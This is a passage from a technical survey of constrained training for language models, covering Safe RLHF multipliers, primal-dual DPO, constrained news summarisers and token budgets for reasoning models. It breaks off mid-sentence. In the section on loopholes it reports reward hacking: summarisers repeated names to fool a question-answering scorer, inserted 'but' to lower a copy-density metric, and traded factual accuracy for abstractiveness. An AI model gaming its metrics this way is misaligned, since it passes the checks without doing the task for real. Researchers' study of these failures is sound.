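$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w)-c(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response with a harmful label and $-1$ for a harmless one. The first term rewards a higher score for the more harmful response. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, and rankings alone could never say where a threshold belongs. The other two terms fix the zero point by pushing harmful responses above 0 and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret 0 as the score of an imaginary response on the border between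 safe and unsafe, to which the labels compare every real response.

If the loss had only the label terms, the score would be the logarithm of the odds that an annotator calls the response harmful. A score of 0 would mean even odds, and −3 would mean a probability of about 5%. The ranking term distorts this scale. The sign of the score is not fully reliable either, as it matched the human label for 95.6% of test responses in the first round of the experiment, 84.5% in the second, and 85.9% in the third.

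Dai and colleagues begin with a per-output constraint, a cost of at most 0 for every response. They replace it with a limit on the mean because reinforcement learning methods do not easily guarantee the safety of every possible response. Training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes tokens more likely when they lead to better results than expected and clips each update so that the policy can't change much at once. It estimates separately how far the reward and the cost of a response depart from expectation. Apart from the clipping, the policy then moves in the direction

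$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\big(\nabla R(\pi)-\lambda\,\nabla C(\pi)\big).$$

Reward and cost have equal weight when $\lambda=1$, and cost has 90% of the weight when $\lambda=9$. Because the two weights always add up to 1, a high multiplier does not amplify sampling noise the way a large fixed weight does. Splitting the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost keeps its weight constant as $\lambda$ changes.

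The multiplier update works on the logarithm, so $\lambda$ always stays positive:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c_k-\tau).$$

Here $\bar c_k$ is a moving average of recent cost scores, which is steadier than the mean of one batch but lags behind changes in the model. As a side effect, the factor $\lambda_k$ on the right makes a small multiplier grow by a smaller percentage than a large one. With $\alpha=0.04$ and a mean cost 5 points over the limit, one update raises a multiplier of 1 by 22%, but a multiplier of 0.01 by only 0.2%. If the multiplier has shrunk during a long stretch of safe behaviour, it will rise slowly when harmful responses return.

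Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, in three rounds. In each round, they collected new responses and labels and trained new reward and cost models before updating the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. The threshold on the mean cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful, and 2.45% of those from the final model, Beaver-v3. In pairwise comparisons by people, Beaver-v3 scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, which on the usual chess scale corresponds to winning 89% and 80% of comparisons.

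The three rounds changed the data, the scorers and the threshold together, so these figures measure the whole pipeline. To isolate the multiplier's effect, Dai and colleagues trained seven models with fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each model against Alpaca. Models with weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved on one quality to the detriment of the other. Those with weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still improved less than the model with the learned multiplier.

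That result is a little surprising, because under an average constraint, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier has the same optimum as the learned one. Either adjusting the weight during training helped, or the seven fixed values missed a good weight. The experiment shows that one run with an adjustable weight can replace a search over weights, though the method has settings of its own. Between the first and second rounds, Dai and colleagues halved the multiplier's starting value and quadrupled its learning rate.

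### What the method can guarantee

The reverse order of play gives the same result if the lowest value of $D$ equals the best reward within the limit. Liu and colleagues prove this property, called strong duality, for policies that can be any probability distribution over a finite set of responses. The mean reward and mean cost are linear in the probabilities. The KL term has a second derivative of $-\beta/p$ for a response of probability $p$, and this curvature gives the objective a single peak. The proof also requires a policy whose mean cost is strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). A chatbot that refuses every doubtful request will often meet this condition.

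Slater's condition also limits how large the multiplier has to be. If $\bar\pi$ is a strictly feasible policy and $\pi^*$ the best one within the limit, then

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{R(\pi^*)-R(\bar\pi)}{\tau-C(\bar\pi)} .$$

For example, if the refusing chatbot gives up 3 points of reward and has a mean cost 6 points below the limit, the right multiplier is at most 0.5. If no policy meets the limit, the multiplier keeps rising and the reward eventually has almost no influence. A multiplier that never stops rising suggests that the threshold may be infeasible.

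Developers often cap the multiplier at $\Lambda$. In the original order of play, the second player then chooses $\Lambda$ whenever the policy is over the limit, so the first player maximises $R(\pi)-\Lambda\max(C(\pi)-\tau,0)$, which is the rectified penalty on the mean cost. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that restricting the multipliers to a bounded set leaves the optimal value unchanged if the set contains an optimal multiplier. Their test on a 70-million-parameter language model shows only that the training objective levels off.

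Strong duality can fail when a neural network represents the policy. Changing one parameter alters the probabilities of many responses, and the problem is no longer convex in the parameters. The network may be unable to represent the best distribution, gradient steps may stop at a poor solution, and the lowest value of the dual function $D$ may be higher than any reward the network can achieve within the limit. The proof does not cover this case, although the results of Safe RLHF suggest that the method may still work well.

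Even a perfect solution limits only the mean. Suppose half of the summariser's articles have twice as much worth reporting as the rest. The same multiplier applies to all of them and settles at 0.075, which gives summaries of 13 words for the articles with less to report and 27 words for the others. The mean meets the limit of 20 words, but half of the summaries exceed it.

Harm scores can also meet a limit on average while many individual responses exceed it. Liu and colleagues report a model with a mean cost of −0.58, against a limit of 0, and a spread of 16.70. If the spread is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly normal, about 49% of the responses are over the limit.

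### Oscillation and the learning rate

The table above used a learning rate of 0.0015. At 0.006, the same summariser never settles at 20 words. A multiplier of 0.0355 gives 28.2 words, and the excess of 8.2 raises the multiplier to 0.0845. That gives 11.8 words, which lowers the multiplier back to 0.0355, and the cycle repeats. The length averages exactly 20 words over training, but the developer has to deploy one model, which will write either 28 words or 12.

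In this example the policy adapts fully to each new multiplier. In practice it takes only a few gradient steps between updates, so it lags behind the multiplier. The multiplier rises for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, and the cost keeps falling below it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows the effect in a simple game where one player chooses $u$ to maximise $uv$ and the other chooses $v$ to minimise it. The solution is $u=v=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time, they spiral away from the solution, and their distance from it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ per step. With $\alpha=0.1$, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

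A small learning rate reduces the swings, but the multiplier may then take most of the training run to reach the right level. The moving average makes the measurement less noisy but adds further delay. Developers therefore have to tune the multiplier's learning rate together with the policy's, which offsets some of the work saved by not searching for a fixed weight.

Dividing scores by their standard deviation within a group of responses can cancel a multiplier, just as it cancelled the length weight in *SumOne* for summaries of equal quality. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) points out that this can happen for harmful prompts in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The paper leaves out the division.

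*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies a related problem, in which raising the multiplier of one constraint also changes the relative influence of the others when several terms share one standard deviation. The method therefore standardises the reward and each cost separately before weighting them, which also made the multipliers steadier. Each multiplier then applies to standardised scores and no longer expresses a trade-off in the original units of reward and cost. The costs in this method are 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the limit on their mean is a limit on the violation rate.

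### Preference training in place of reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF needs a reward model and a cost model in addition to the policy, and it has to generate new responses throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for the problem without constraints, needs neither. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Read backwards, the formula expresses the difference in reward between two responses through their probabilities:

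$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} .$$

When there is no constraint, a developer can fit the policy directly to stored preferences without training a reward model. A constraint changes the relevant score to $r-\lambda c$, and nobody has collected preferences for that combination. Liu and colleagues solved this in 2024 by training reward and cost models and using them to relabel the stored pairs for each new $\lambda$.

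Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid the relabelling. They first run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness preferences, which gives a model $\pi_r$. They then rearrange the formula for $r-\lambda c$ so that it expresses the difference in cost, and use $\pi_r$ to supply the reward. The reference model cancels. For a pair with a more harmful response $y_w$ and a safer response $y_l$, the loss becomes

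$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

This loss is the DPO loss with the safer response as the preferred one, the helpful model $\pi_r$ as the reference and $\beta/\lambda$ as the weight of the KL penalty. A larger $\lambda$ weakens the penalty, which lets the policy move further from the helpful model. Each round of the full algorithm trains a policy with this loss, estimates the policy's mean cost from annotators' safe-or-unsafe judgements and updates $\lambda$ with the usual rule, up to a cap. The method trains two models, compared with three for Safe RLHF.

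The convergence theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. It also assumes bounded scores, a strictly feasible policy and a known bound on the multiplier. After $K$ rounds, the loss of reward and the amount by which the mean cost exceeds its limit are at most of order $1/\sqrt K$, plus errors from limited data. Halving the $1/\sqrt K$ term takes four times as many rounds, each of which requires training a language model.

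The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all $K$ rounds, so the last model could still be a poor one if training oscillates. The theory also treats every prompt–response pair as a separate unknown, and the error terms grow with the number of possible pairs. Language models have so many that the bound is too loose to be informative for a real dataset. A second version collects new preferences during training, so the stored data no longer has to cover the relevant responses, but its bound also grows with the number of pairs. Du and colleagues leave the extension to neural network policies as an open problem because the optimization is then non-convex.

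Their experiments also depart from the theorem. Most fix the multiplier $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. One version starts from the model with $\lambda=2$ and adjusts the multiplier for 20 training steps, using an existing cost model in place of annotators. The multiplier rose while the cost was over the limit and fell once it was under. According to the paper, this took less than an hour and clearly improved on the starting model. Beaver-v3 still scored better than all versions on safety prompts, but it reportedly needed eight GPUs, while the versions with fixed $\lambda$ fit on one.

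The evidence for the adjustable version is inconsistent, and the experiments support the rearranged loss better than they support learning the multiplier. In one of the paper's tables, the adjustable version has a mean cost of 3.05 and a mean reward of −9.96 at its chosen threshold of 1.495. In another table, which uses the same test set and scorers, the version with $\lambda$ fixed at 3 does better on both measures, with a mean cost of −10.60 and a mean reward of 0.14. The adjustable version's results were also very sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 increased the mean cost from −2.47 to 5.63 and the mean reward from −12.34 to 1.66.

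### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues address the oscillation itself. Their optimistic method predicts the next policy and the next multiplier, and bases each actual update on the other side's prediction. For the multiplier, the practical version replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with

$$2g_t-g_{t-1}=g_t+(g_t-g_{t-1}),$$

which extends the latest trend by one step. Suppose the mean cost falls from 5 points over the limit to 3 and then to 1. The ordinary rule raises the multiplier at each of these measurements. The optimistic rule uses $2\cdot3-5=1$ at the second and $2\cdot1-3=-1$ at the third, so the multiplier starts to fall before the cost reaches the limit. This counteracts the delay that drives the oscillation.

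They illustrate the difference with a policy that has only two possible responses. The first earns a reward of 1 and may appear at most 30% of the time, and the second earns 0. The reference model already gives the first response 30% of the time, and the KL weight is 0.05. At the solution, the policy equals the reference model and the multiplier is 1. Small errors in the multiplier greatly change the best policy, which gives the first response 76% of the time when the multiplier is 0.9 but only 5% when it is 1.1. With step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary updates oscillated without converging, while the optimistic ones converged.

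The step size contributes to that failure. When the ordinary method updates the policy and the multiplier simultaneously, a calculation near the solution shows that it spirals inwards at step sizes below about 0.24, because the KL term damps the motion, and outwards above that. The optimistic method tolerates larger steps.

The main theorem concerns the last policy, the one a developer would deploy. It assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists, that scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability. The distance from the solution is defined as the KL divergence between the optimal and current policies plus the squared error of the multipliers. If each round can optimize over all probability distributions, this distance has an upper bound that shrinks by a constant factor each round.

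For policies with parameters, Li and colleagues also assume that log-probabilities change smoothly with the parameters and that each update has a bounded error. The last policy then ends up in a neighbourhood of the solution whose size depends on the update errors and on the minimum probability of a response, which is tiny for a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than $10^{45}$ ten-token responses, so the least likely has a probability below $10^{-45}$. The theorem gives no practical estimate of how close a trained chatbot will be to the limit.

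The experiment on Alpaca-7B used the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. It applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier and trained the policy with standard PPO. The optimistic version met the safety limit and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended with worse safety. The learning rates were deliberately set high to make the ordinary method unstable, at about five times Safe RLHF's rate for the policy and at least twelve times for the multiplier. The comparison supports the claim that the correction makes training more robust to poorly chosen learning rates, but it does not test whether the correction helps when they are well tuned.

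## Summaries held to limits on length and question-answering score

Two years before Safe RLHF, Chan and colleagues used learned multipliers to train news summarisers. They set limits on length, repetition and how well a question-answering model could answer questions from the summary. They also trained a version with fixed, tuned penalties on the same costs, so their results show how much the thresholds contributed.

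Chan and colleagues started from a method of controlling length that uses no cost function. Fan, Grangier and Auli (2017), in *Controllable Abstractive Summarization*, sorted training summaries into ten length bins with about the same number of summaries in each. They put a marker for the right bin in front of every article, and the model learned to associate markers with lengths. At test time, the user picks the marker. This training only teaches the model to predict the next word of a human-written reference summary, and it never penalises a summary for having the wrong length. When Chan and colleagues tested this model, only 48% of its summaries fell in the requested bin.

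They kept the markers and added a second stage of training with costs. They applied it to a pointer-generator network, which can copy words directly from the article, and to DistilGPT2, a compressed version of the language model GPT-2. The reward was BERTScore, which measures similarity to the reference summary by comparing how the language model BERT represents the words, so a good paraphrase can score well.

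### The costs and their limits

In the experiments, the length cost was not the number of words minus a limit, as in the paper's opening example, but the distance between two bins. If the user requests bin $i^*$ and the summary falls in bin $i(y)$, the constraint is

$$\frac{|i(y)-i^*|}{10}\le 0 .$$

Dividing by 10 keeps the cost from dominating the training signal. Summaries that are too short now have the same cost as summaries that are too long, so a short one can no longer offset a long one. The bins measure length only coarsely, though. The first covers summaries of up to 33 words, and the second ends at about 37. If the user requests the second bin, a 10-word summary and a 38-word summary both have a cost of 0.1, although the 10-word summary is more than 20 words too short and the 38-word summary is only one word too long.

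The limit on repeated three-word sequences is also 0, and because neither cost can be negative, both limits in effect apply to every summary.

The question-answering cost belongs to a different task, in which the user names people, places or organisations and the summary should give the key facts about them. During training, the program makes questions from the reference summary by blanking out one name at a time. "Arsenal beat Chelsea 3-1 yesterday" becomes two questions, one without "Arsenal" and one without "Chelsea". A BERT model then looks for each missing name in the generated summary. The F1 score compares its answers with the correct names and gives partial credit for partial matches. With $\text{QA-F1}(y)$ for the score, the constraint is

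$$-\text{QA-F1}(y)\le -0.9 ,$$

which requires a score of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chan and colleagues trained the BERT model first on a public reading-comprehension dataset and then on about 350,000 examples of their own. Nearly a third of these had no valid answer, to teach the model to reject poor summaries. Some came from sentences in which one name had replaced another.

A third task controls how much a summary copies from the article. Its measure is the density of copied text,

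$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{f}|f|^2 ,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of words in the summary and $|f|$ the length of each copied sequence. The square makes one long copied passage count for more than several short ones. A density above 3.3 counts as low abstractiveness, 1.3 to 3.3 as medium and anything lower as high. The cost is the distance between the requested level and the actual one, divided by 3, with a limit of 0.

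### Large gains on length, almost none on questions

The main length test used 11,490 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories with summaries. For each article, the models had to write a summary in the same length bin as the reference summary. Training with constraints raised the share of summaries in the requested bin from 74.09% to 94.37% for the pointer-generator and from 50.74% to 70.13% for DistilGPT2. ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with the reference summaries, also rose from 35.07 to 39.77 for the pointer-generator and from 39.28 to 41.72 for DistilGPT2.

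These are large improvements, but a limit of 0 allows no violations, and the violation rates after training were still 5.6% and 29.9%. Chan and colleagues suggest that DistilGPT2's extensive pretraining makes it harder to adapt. They also froze its bottom four layers during this stage, which may have contributed.

The models fell much further short of the question-answering limit, a QA-F1 threshold of 0.9. Training raised DistilGPT2's score from 0.353 to 0.360 (35.32 to 36.00 in the paper, which uses percentages), closing about 1% of the gap. The pointer-generator improved more, from 0.235 to 0.304, but this closed only a tenth of its gap.

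No system in the comparison scored above 0.36, not even one that selects whole sentences from the article, so the threshold may have been infeasible for models of this kind. A summary can answer a question about who beat Chelsea only if it includes that fact, which the human writer chose to report but another good summary might leave out. The comparison doesn't include the reference summaries' own score, which would have shown how much of the shortfall was due to the BERT model.

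Human ratings improved more than QA-F1 did. Annotators rated DistilGPT2's summaries of 100 articles on how well they covered the requested names, and the score rose from 3.33 out of 5 before the constrained training to 3.92 after it. The share of requested names that appear in the summary also rose, from 82.31% to 93.37%. A summary can mention Chelsea, and so look more relevant, without containing the answer to the question.

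### The comparison with tuned penalties

For the fixed-penalty version, Chan and colleagues subtracted weighted costs from BERTScore and tuned the weights on validation data, settling on 0.4 for bin distance and 0.6 for repetition in the length task. The table compares the two versions of DistilGPT2 with the model before this stage of training. Newsroom-b is a selection of newspaper articles with a balanced mix of abstractiveness levels.

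| Measure | Before | Fixed penalties | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In requested length bin | 50.74% | 69.71% | 70.13% |
| QA-F1 (threshold 0.9) | 0.353 | 0.357 | 0.360 |
| Requested names that appear | 82.31% | 94.46% | 93.37% |
| Medium abstractiveness, CNN/DailyMail | 1.93% | 55.67% | 62.60% |
| High abstractiveness, CNN/DailyMail | 0.01% | 2.09% | 1.94% |
| Medium abstractiveness, Newsroom-b | 0.47% | 72.37% | 72.48% |
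| High abstractiveness, Newsroom-b | 0.37% | 80.95% | 87.09% |

The difference of 0.42 percentage points on length is about 48 of the 11,490 summaries. The thresholds are clearly better in only two rows, both on abstractiveness, where they add 6 or 7 points. Almost all of the improvement over the original model therefore comes from training on the costs rather than from the thresholds, and a well-chosen fixed weight achieves most of it.

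The main advantage of thresholds was that they needed less tuning. The fixed-penalty version needed two weights for length, three for names and three for abstractiveness, and one of the abstractiveness weights had to change from 0.3 to 0.4 between the two datasets. With thresholds, Chan and colleagues had to choose only the 0.9 for QA-F1, because all the other limits were 0. They argue that this value is easier to choose than a weight because everyone knows that a good score is near 1.

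That argument would be stronger if the model had come close to the threshold. When a model never reaches the threshold, the threshold mainly sets how fast the penalty grows. At a score of 0.36, the shortfall is 0.54 with a threshold of 0.9 and 0.44 with a threshold of 0.8, so the lower threshold would make the multiplier rise about a fifth more slowly and change little else.

On CNN/DailyMail, 98% of DistilGPT2's summaries still violated the limit of 0 for high abstractiveness after training. Only 4.56% of the training summaries in that collection are highly abstractive, so the model had few examples to learn from. The pointer-generator's violation rate on the same task was 48.62%.

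### A multiplier that can only rise

A multiplier falls only when the measured cost is under the limit, which can't happen if the cost is never negative and the limit is 0. After $K$ updates with learning rate $\alpha$, the multiplier is

$$\lambda_K=\lambda_0+\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k ,$$

where $c_k$ is the cost at update $k$. Chan and colleagues started at $\lambda_0=0.01$. Every violation in the training run adds to the weight permanently, and a compliant summary leaves it unchanged. Their plots for the pointer-generator show this: the costs for bin distance and repetition fell during training, while both multipliers kept increasing.

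Such a multiplier need not settle at any level. The bound from Slater's condition doesn't apply, because no policy has a mean cost below 0, and violations never stop entirely, because every text keeps some probability. The final weight depends on the learning rate and on when training ends. In effect, the method is a penalty whose weight increases on a schedule, and faster while violations are frequent. That may be a sensible way to train, but the final weight doesn't measure how much the constraint reduces the reward.

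A small positive limit would allow the multiplier to fall. If 5% of summaries miss the requested bin by one, the mean cost is 0.005. With that as the limit, the multiplier would decrease whenever the mean cost was lower. Token budgets also allow the multiplier to fall. In *LACONIC*, Liu and colleagues define the cost as the excess over the budget divided by the budget, so a response of half the permitted length has a cost of −0.5 and lowers the multiplier.

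The QA-F1 multiplier can also fall in principle, because the limit is below the maximum score. A perfect summary scores 0.1 above the limit and one that answers nothing scores 0.9 below it, so nine perfect summaries are needed to offset one complete failure. With an average score of 0.36, the multiplier would almost always rise.

### Loopholes in the costs

The model learned to lower these costs in unwanted ways. Under the question-answering constraint, it repeated the requested names within a sentence. The BERT model picks its answers from the words of the summary, so repeating a name made BERT more likely to pick it. The limit on three-word repetition did not catch this, because most names have only one or two words. Chan and colleagues therefore added another cost, the share of sentences that repeat a requested name, with a limit of 0.

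In the abstractiveness task, the model inserted the word "but" into copied phrases, even where there was no contrast. This worked because of how density is calculated. A summary made up of copied six-word phrases has a density of $36/6=6$, which is low abstractiveness. Inserting "but" in the middle of every phrase splits it into two copied three-word sequences, which lowers the density to $(9+9)/7\approx2.6$. The summary then counts as moderately abstractive, although it still consists almost entirely of the article's words.

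A program can't easily tell whether "but" is appropriate in a sentence, so the added constraint uses a cruder test. The cost is 1 if the summary contains "but" and the reference summary doesn't, and 0 otherwise, with a limit of 0. Chan and colleagues note that the same test could cover other connecting words if a model starts to misuse them. Somebody has to read the summaries to notice the misuse, and each fix adds a constraint with its own multiplier.

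The costs also did not constrain factual accuracy. On Newsroom-b, annotators judged 96% of DistilGPT2's summaries faithful to the article when low abstractiveness was requested, compared with 66% at the medium and high levels. In one example, the article reports that Manchester United have announced a sponsorship contract, but the most abstractive summary describes the club as still hoping to secure one. Paraphrasing is harder than copying, and the model met the limit on copied text partly by sacrificing accuracy.

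### Measuring and correcting each summary

Much of the more recent work controls summary length at test time without changing the summariser's weights. One reason is that large language models follow instructions well enough to get close to a target length but are poor at counting. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models back their own summaries and asked how long they were. The errors grew with the length of the text, and among the Qwen3 models, the one that estimated length more accurately also kept closer to its targets.

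One way to control length is to have an external program count the tokens, words or sentences so far and insert that number after each sentence, before the model continues. On summaries of US government reports, this raised the share of Qwen3-8B outputs within 10 tokens of the target from 15% to 58%, while quality ratings fell slightly, from 4.96 to 4.84. On general questions, the model sometimes reached the target length but gave a worse answer, which further training corrected. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) instead has the model plan its text and count the words itself, which improved adherence to length targets by up to 37.6% for some models.

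Another option is to check finished summaries. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, first measured which units of length a small Llama 3 model handles well. When asked for two sentences, it produced exactly two 99% of the time, but it came close to a target of 150 characters only 7% of the time. Converting the character target into words, at 6.3 characters per word, raised that figure to 52%. They then generated several summaries and kept the one closest to the target, or asked the model to revise a summary that missed the target.

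On CNN/DailyMail, sampling several summaries raised compliance with a target word count from 67.7% to 94.0%. Combining sampling with revision raised it to 99.7%, and ROUGE scores hardly changed. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2021, because they count summaries within a percentage of the target length rather than within a length bin. But near-perfect compliance without any training suggests that checking outputs is now easier than training a model to control length, which a program can measure exactly.

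Character limits remain difficult for models that write from left to right, because they can't revise earlier words within the same pass. Castle, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Character-Length Control in Summarization with Diffusion Language Models*, use models that start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over many passes. Before each round of filling, their method, DELTA, estimates the final length. It adds the characters of the tokens already in place to an expected length for every blank,

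$$\hat L=\sum_{\text{filled}}\ell(x_i)+\sum_{\text{blank}}\sum_{v}q_{i,v}\,\ell(v),$$

where $\ell$ is the length of a token in characters and $q_{i,v}$ the probability that token $v$ will fill position $i$. If the estimate is too high, the method removes some of the blanks about which the model is least certain. If it is too low, it inserts new ones.

More than 98% of DELTA's summaries on all three test sets were within 10 characters of the target length. For scientific abstracts, which average 969 characters, the best left-to-right method in the comparison came that close 22.9% of the time. In a small test with people, DELTA's news summaries scored 4.27 out of 5, and the two left-to-right systems scored 4.31 and 4.32. DELTA did worse on the abstracts, where an automatic judge rated the coherence of one version at 3.60, against 4.78 for the best left-to-right method. DELTA also took about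 four times as long on CNN/DailyMail.

### Several attributes at once

In *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) set a threshold for each attribute of a summary and had the model rewrite the summary up to 20 times until it passed. For length, the summary had to be within 5 percentage points of a target share of the article. GPT-4o failed in 70% of cases when the prompt only asked it to try again, and every success came on the first attempt. It always succeeded when the prompt also showed how to calculate the ratio and asked it to explain its error. With the same guidance, the failure rate on long meeting transcripts was 14%. These models are now two years old, but their age matters less to the paper's finding that correcting one attribute often undid the correction of another. For instance, cutting a summary to length also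 changes the share of its words that come from the article.

The order of the corrections therefore matters. *Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2025) introduces PACO, a method that searches for a good order by building a tree in which each node is a complete summary and each branch adjusts one attribute. On meeting transcripts, PACO reduced the average length error of Llama-3.3-70B from 15.72 to 7.63 words. Random sequences of corrections with the same number of attempts reduced it to 11.16, so more than half of the improvement came from making more attempts.

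PACO selects its final summary by a weighted score with two terms. The first rises with a lower average error on length, copying and the density of names. The second measures how well the summary fits the requested topic and speaker. The selected summary can therefore miss any individual target, as it can under a fixed penalty.

### Useful content within a length limit

Researchers who want to control content as well as length still mostly train the summariser. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, use an automatic evaluator that scores how completely and how concisely a summary covers the key facts. The user can ask for a more complete summary, a more concise one or a balance of the two, and training changes the ratio of the scores accordingly. They choose the weights of the training terms by cross-validation. The method sets no threshold, so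 a user can't require a summary to include, for example, nine out of ten key facts.

Penalising only length can make summaries lose important content. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains a model to summarise long chains of reasoning so that the reasoning can continue from the summary. One experiment kept the length penalty but removed the term that rewards summaries for preserving how the reasoning continues. The median summary shrank to 139 tokens and almost none hit the maximum length, but accuracy on the reasoning tasks dropped by 11.2 points.

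*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest recent counterpart to the question-answering constraint. Its summariser reads a scientific paper or a conversation in chunks and updates a summary of at most $K$ tokens, which a separate model later uses, for example to answer questions about the paper. *MaxIM* limits only the summary's length and includes performance on the questions in the reward. Training therefore pushes that performance as high as the length limit allows, and nobody has to guess an achievable score in advance.

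To give the summariser feedback after every update, a second model $q$ estimates how much the current summary $z$ helps to predict the correct answers $Y$:

$$\log q(Y\mid z)-\log q(Y).$$

Subtracting the second term corrects for questions the model could answer without a summary. But the summariser can still get a high reward by inventing plausible text that happens to fit the answers. Jeong and colleagues therefore add a reward for summaries that contain information about what the model has read.

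They also derive a limit on what any summariser can achieve. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, a summary of at most $K$ tokens can carry no more than $K\log|V|+\log 2$ nats of information. If the answers require more than that, the summary will lose some of them, however well the summariser is trained. The bound is loose because real sentences carry far less information than their tokens could, so a question-answering threshold can be infeasible even when the length limit is well above the minimum the formula gives.

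## Token budgets for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and reinforcement learning has made that working very long. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that during the development of DeepSeek-R1, the model's reasoning grew longer as its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, although nobody had programmed it to think longer. Chen and colleagues attribute the excess length to rewards that depend only on the final answer. Another round of checking may make a correct answer slightly more likely, and such rewards don't penalize the extra tokens.

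Long reasoning uses computing time and delays the answer. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a small model from the DeepSeek-R1 family still had no answer to the first problem of AIME 2025 after 32,000 tokens. When they sampled many answers to the same questions, the longest correct ones were two to three times as long as the shortest, so much of the reasoning is unnecessary.

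More reasoning helps up to a point. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 47 game-programming tasks at three levels of effort. The model solved 7 tasks with an average of 37,699 reasoning tokens per task, 19 with 138,232, and 18 with 189,210. A difference of one task means little, but the extra 51,000 tokens per task at the highest level did not increase the number of tasks solved.

A fixed penalty per token can easily shorten outputs too much. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the mean length fell from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The optimiser worked as it should, since the penalised reward rose from $0.539-0.392=0.147$ to $0.356-0.147=0.209$, but the weight did not reflect the trade-off the developer wanted.

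### The average budget and the clipped cost

LACONIC, the method of Liu and colleagues from February 2026, replaces the price with a budget of $B$ tokens. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[|y|\big]\le B ,$$

where the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual Lagrangian method would subtract $\lambda\,(|y|-B)/B$ from the reward of each response. This linear cost is negative for any response within the budget, so short responses earn a bonus.

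With a budget of 2,000 tokens and $\lambda=0.5$, a wrong answer of 10 tokens scores 0.4975, almost as much as a correct answer of 4,000 tokens, which scores 0.5. On a problem that the model always gets wrong, only length affects the score, so the shortest response scores highest. LACONIC trains with GRPO, whose normalisation cancels $\lambda$ on such problems, as it cancelled the length weight in *SumOne*.

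When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the linear cost, training accuracy dropped from 40% to 8% and the mean length fell below 10 tokens. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) reports a similar collapse with explicit length penalties. In LACONIC's experiments the collapse was temporary, because the multiplier falls once the mean length is under the budget. The final Qwen model was only 0.06 points less accurate than one trained with LACONIC's own cost. The linear cost did more lasting damage to DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. That model reached 47.37% accuracy with 3,281 tokens, compared with 48.33% and 2,119 tokens under LACONIC's cost.

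LACONIC therefore rectifies, or clips, the cost of each response:

$$c(x,y)=\max\left(\frac{|y|-B}{B},\,0\right).$$

The wrong answer of 10 tokens now scores 0, and the correct one of 4,000 tokens still scores 0.5.

### The multiplier and its ceiling

The algorithm updates the multiplier in the usual way, with learning rate $\eta$ and the mean length $\bar L$ of the latest batch, but it also imposes a ceiling $\Lambda$:

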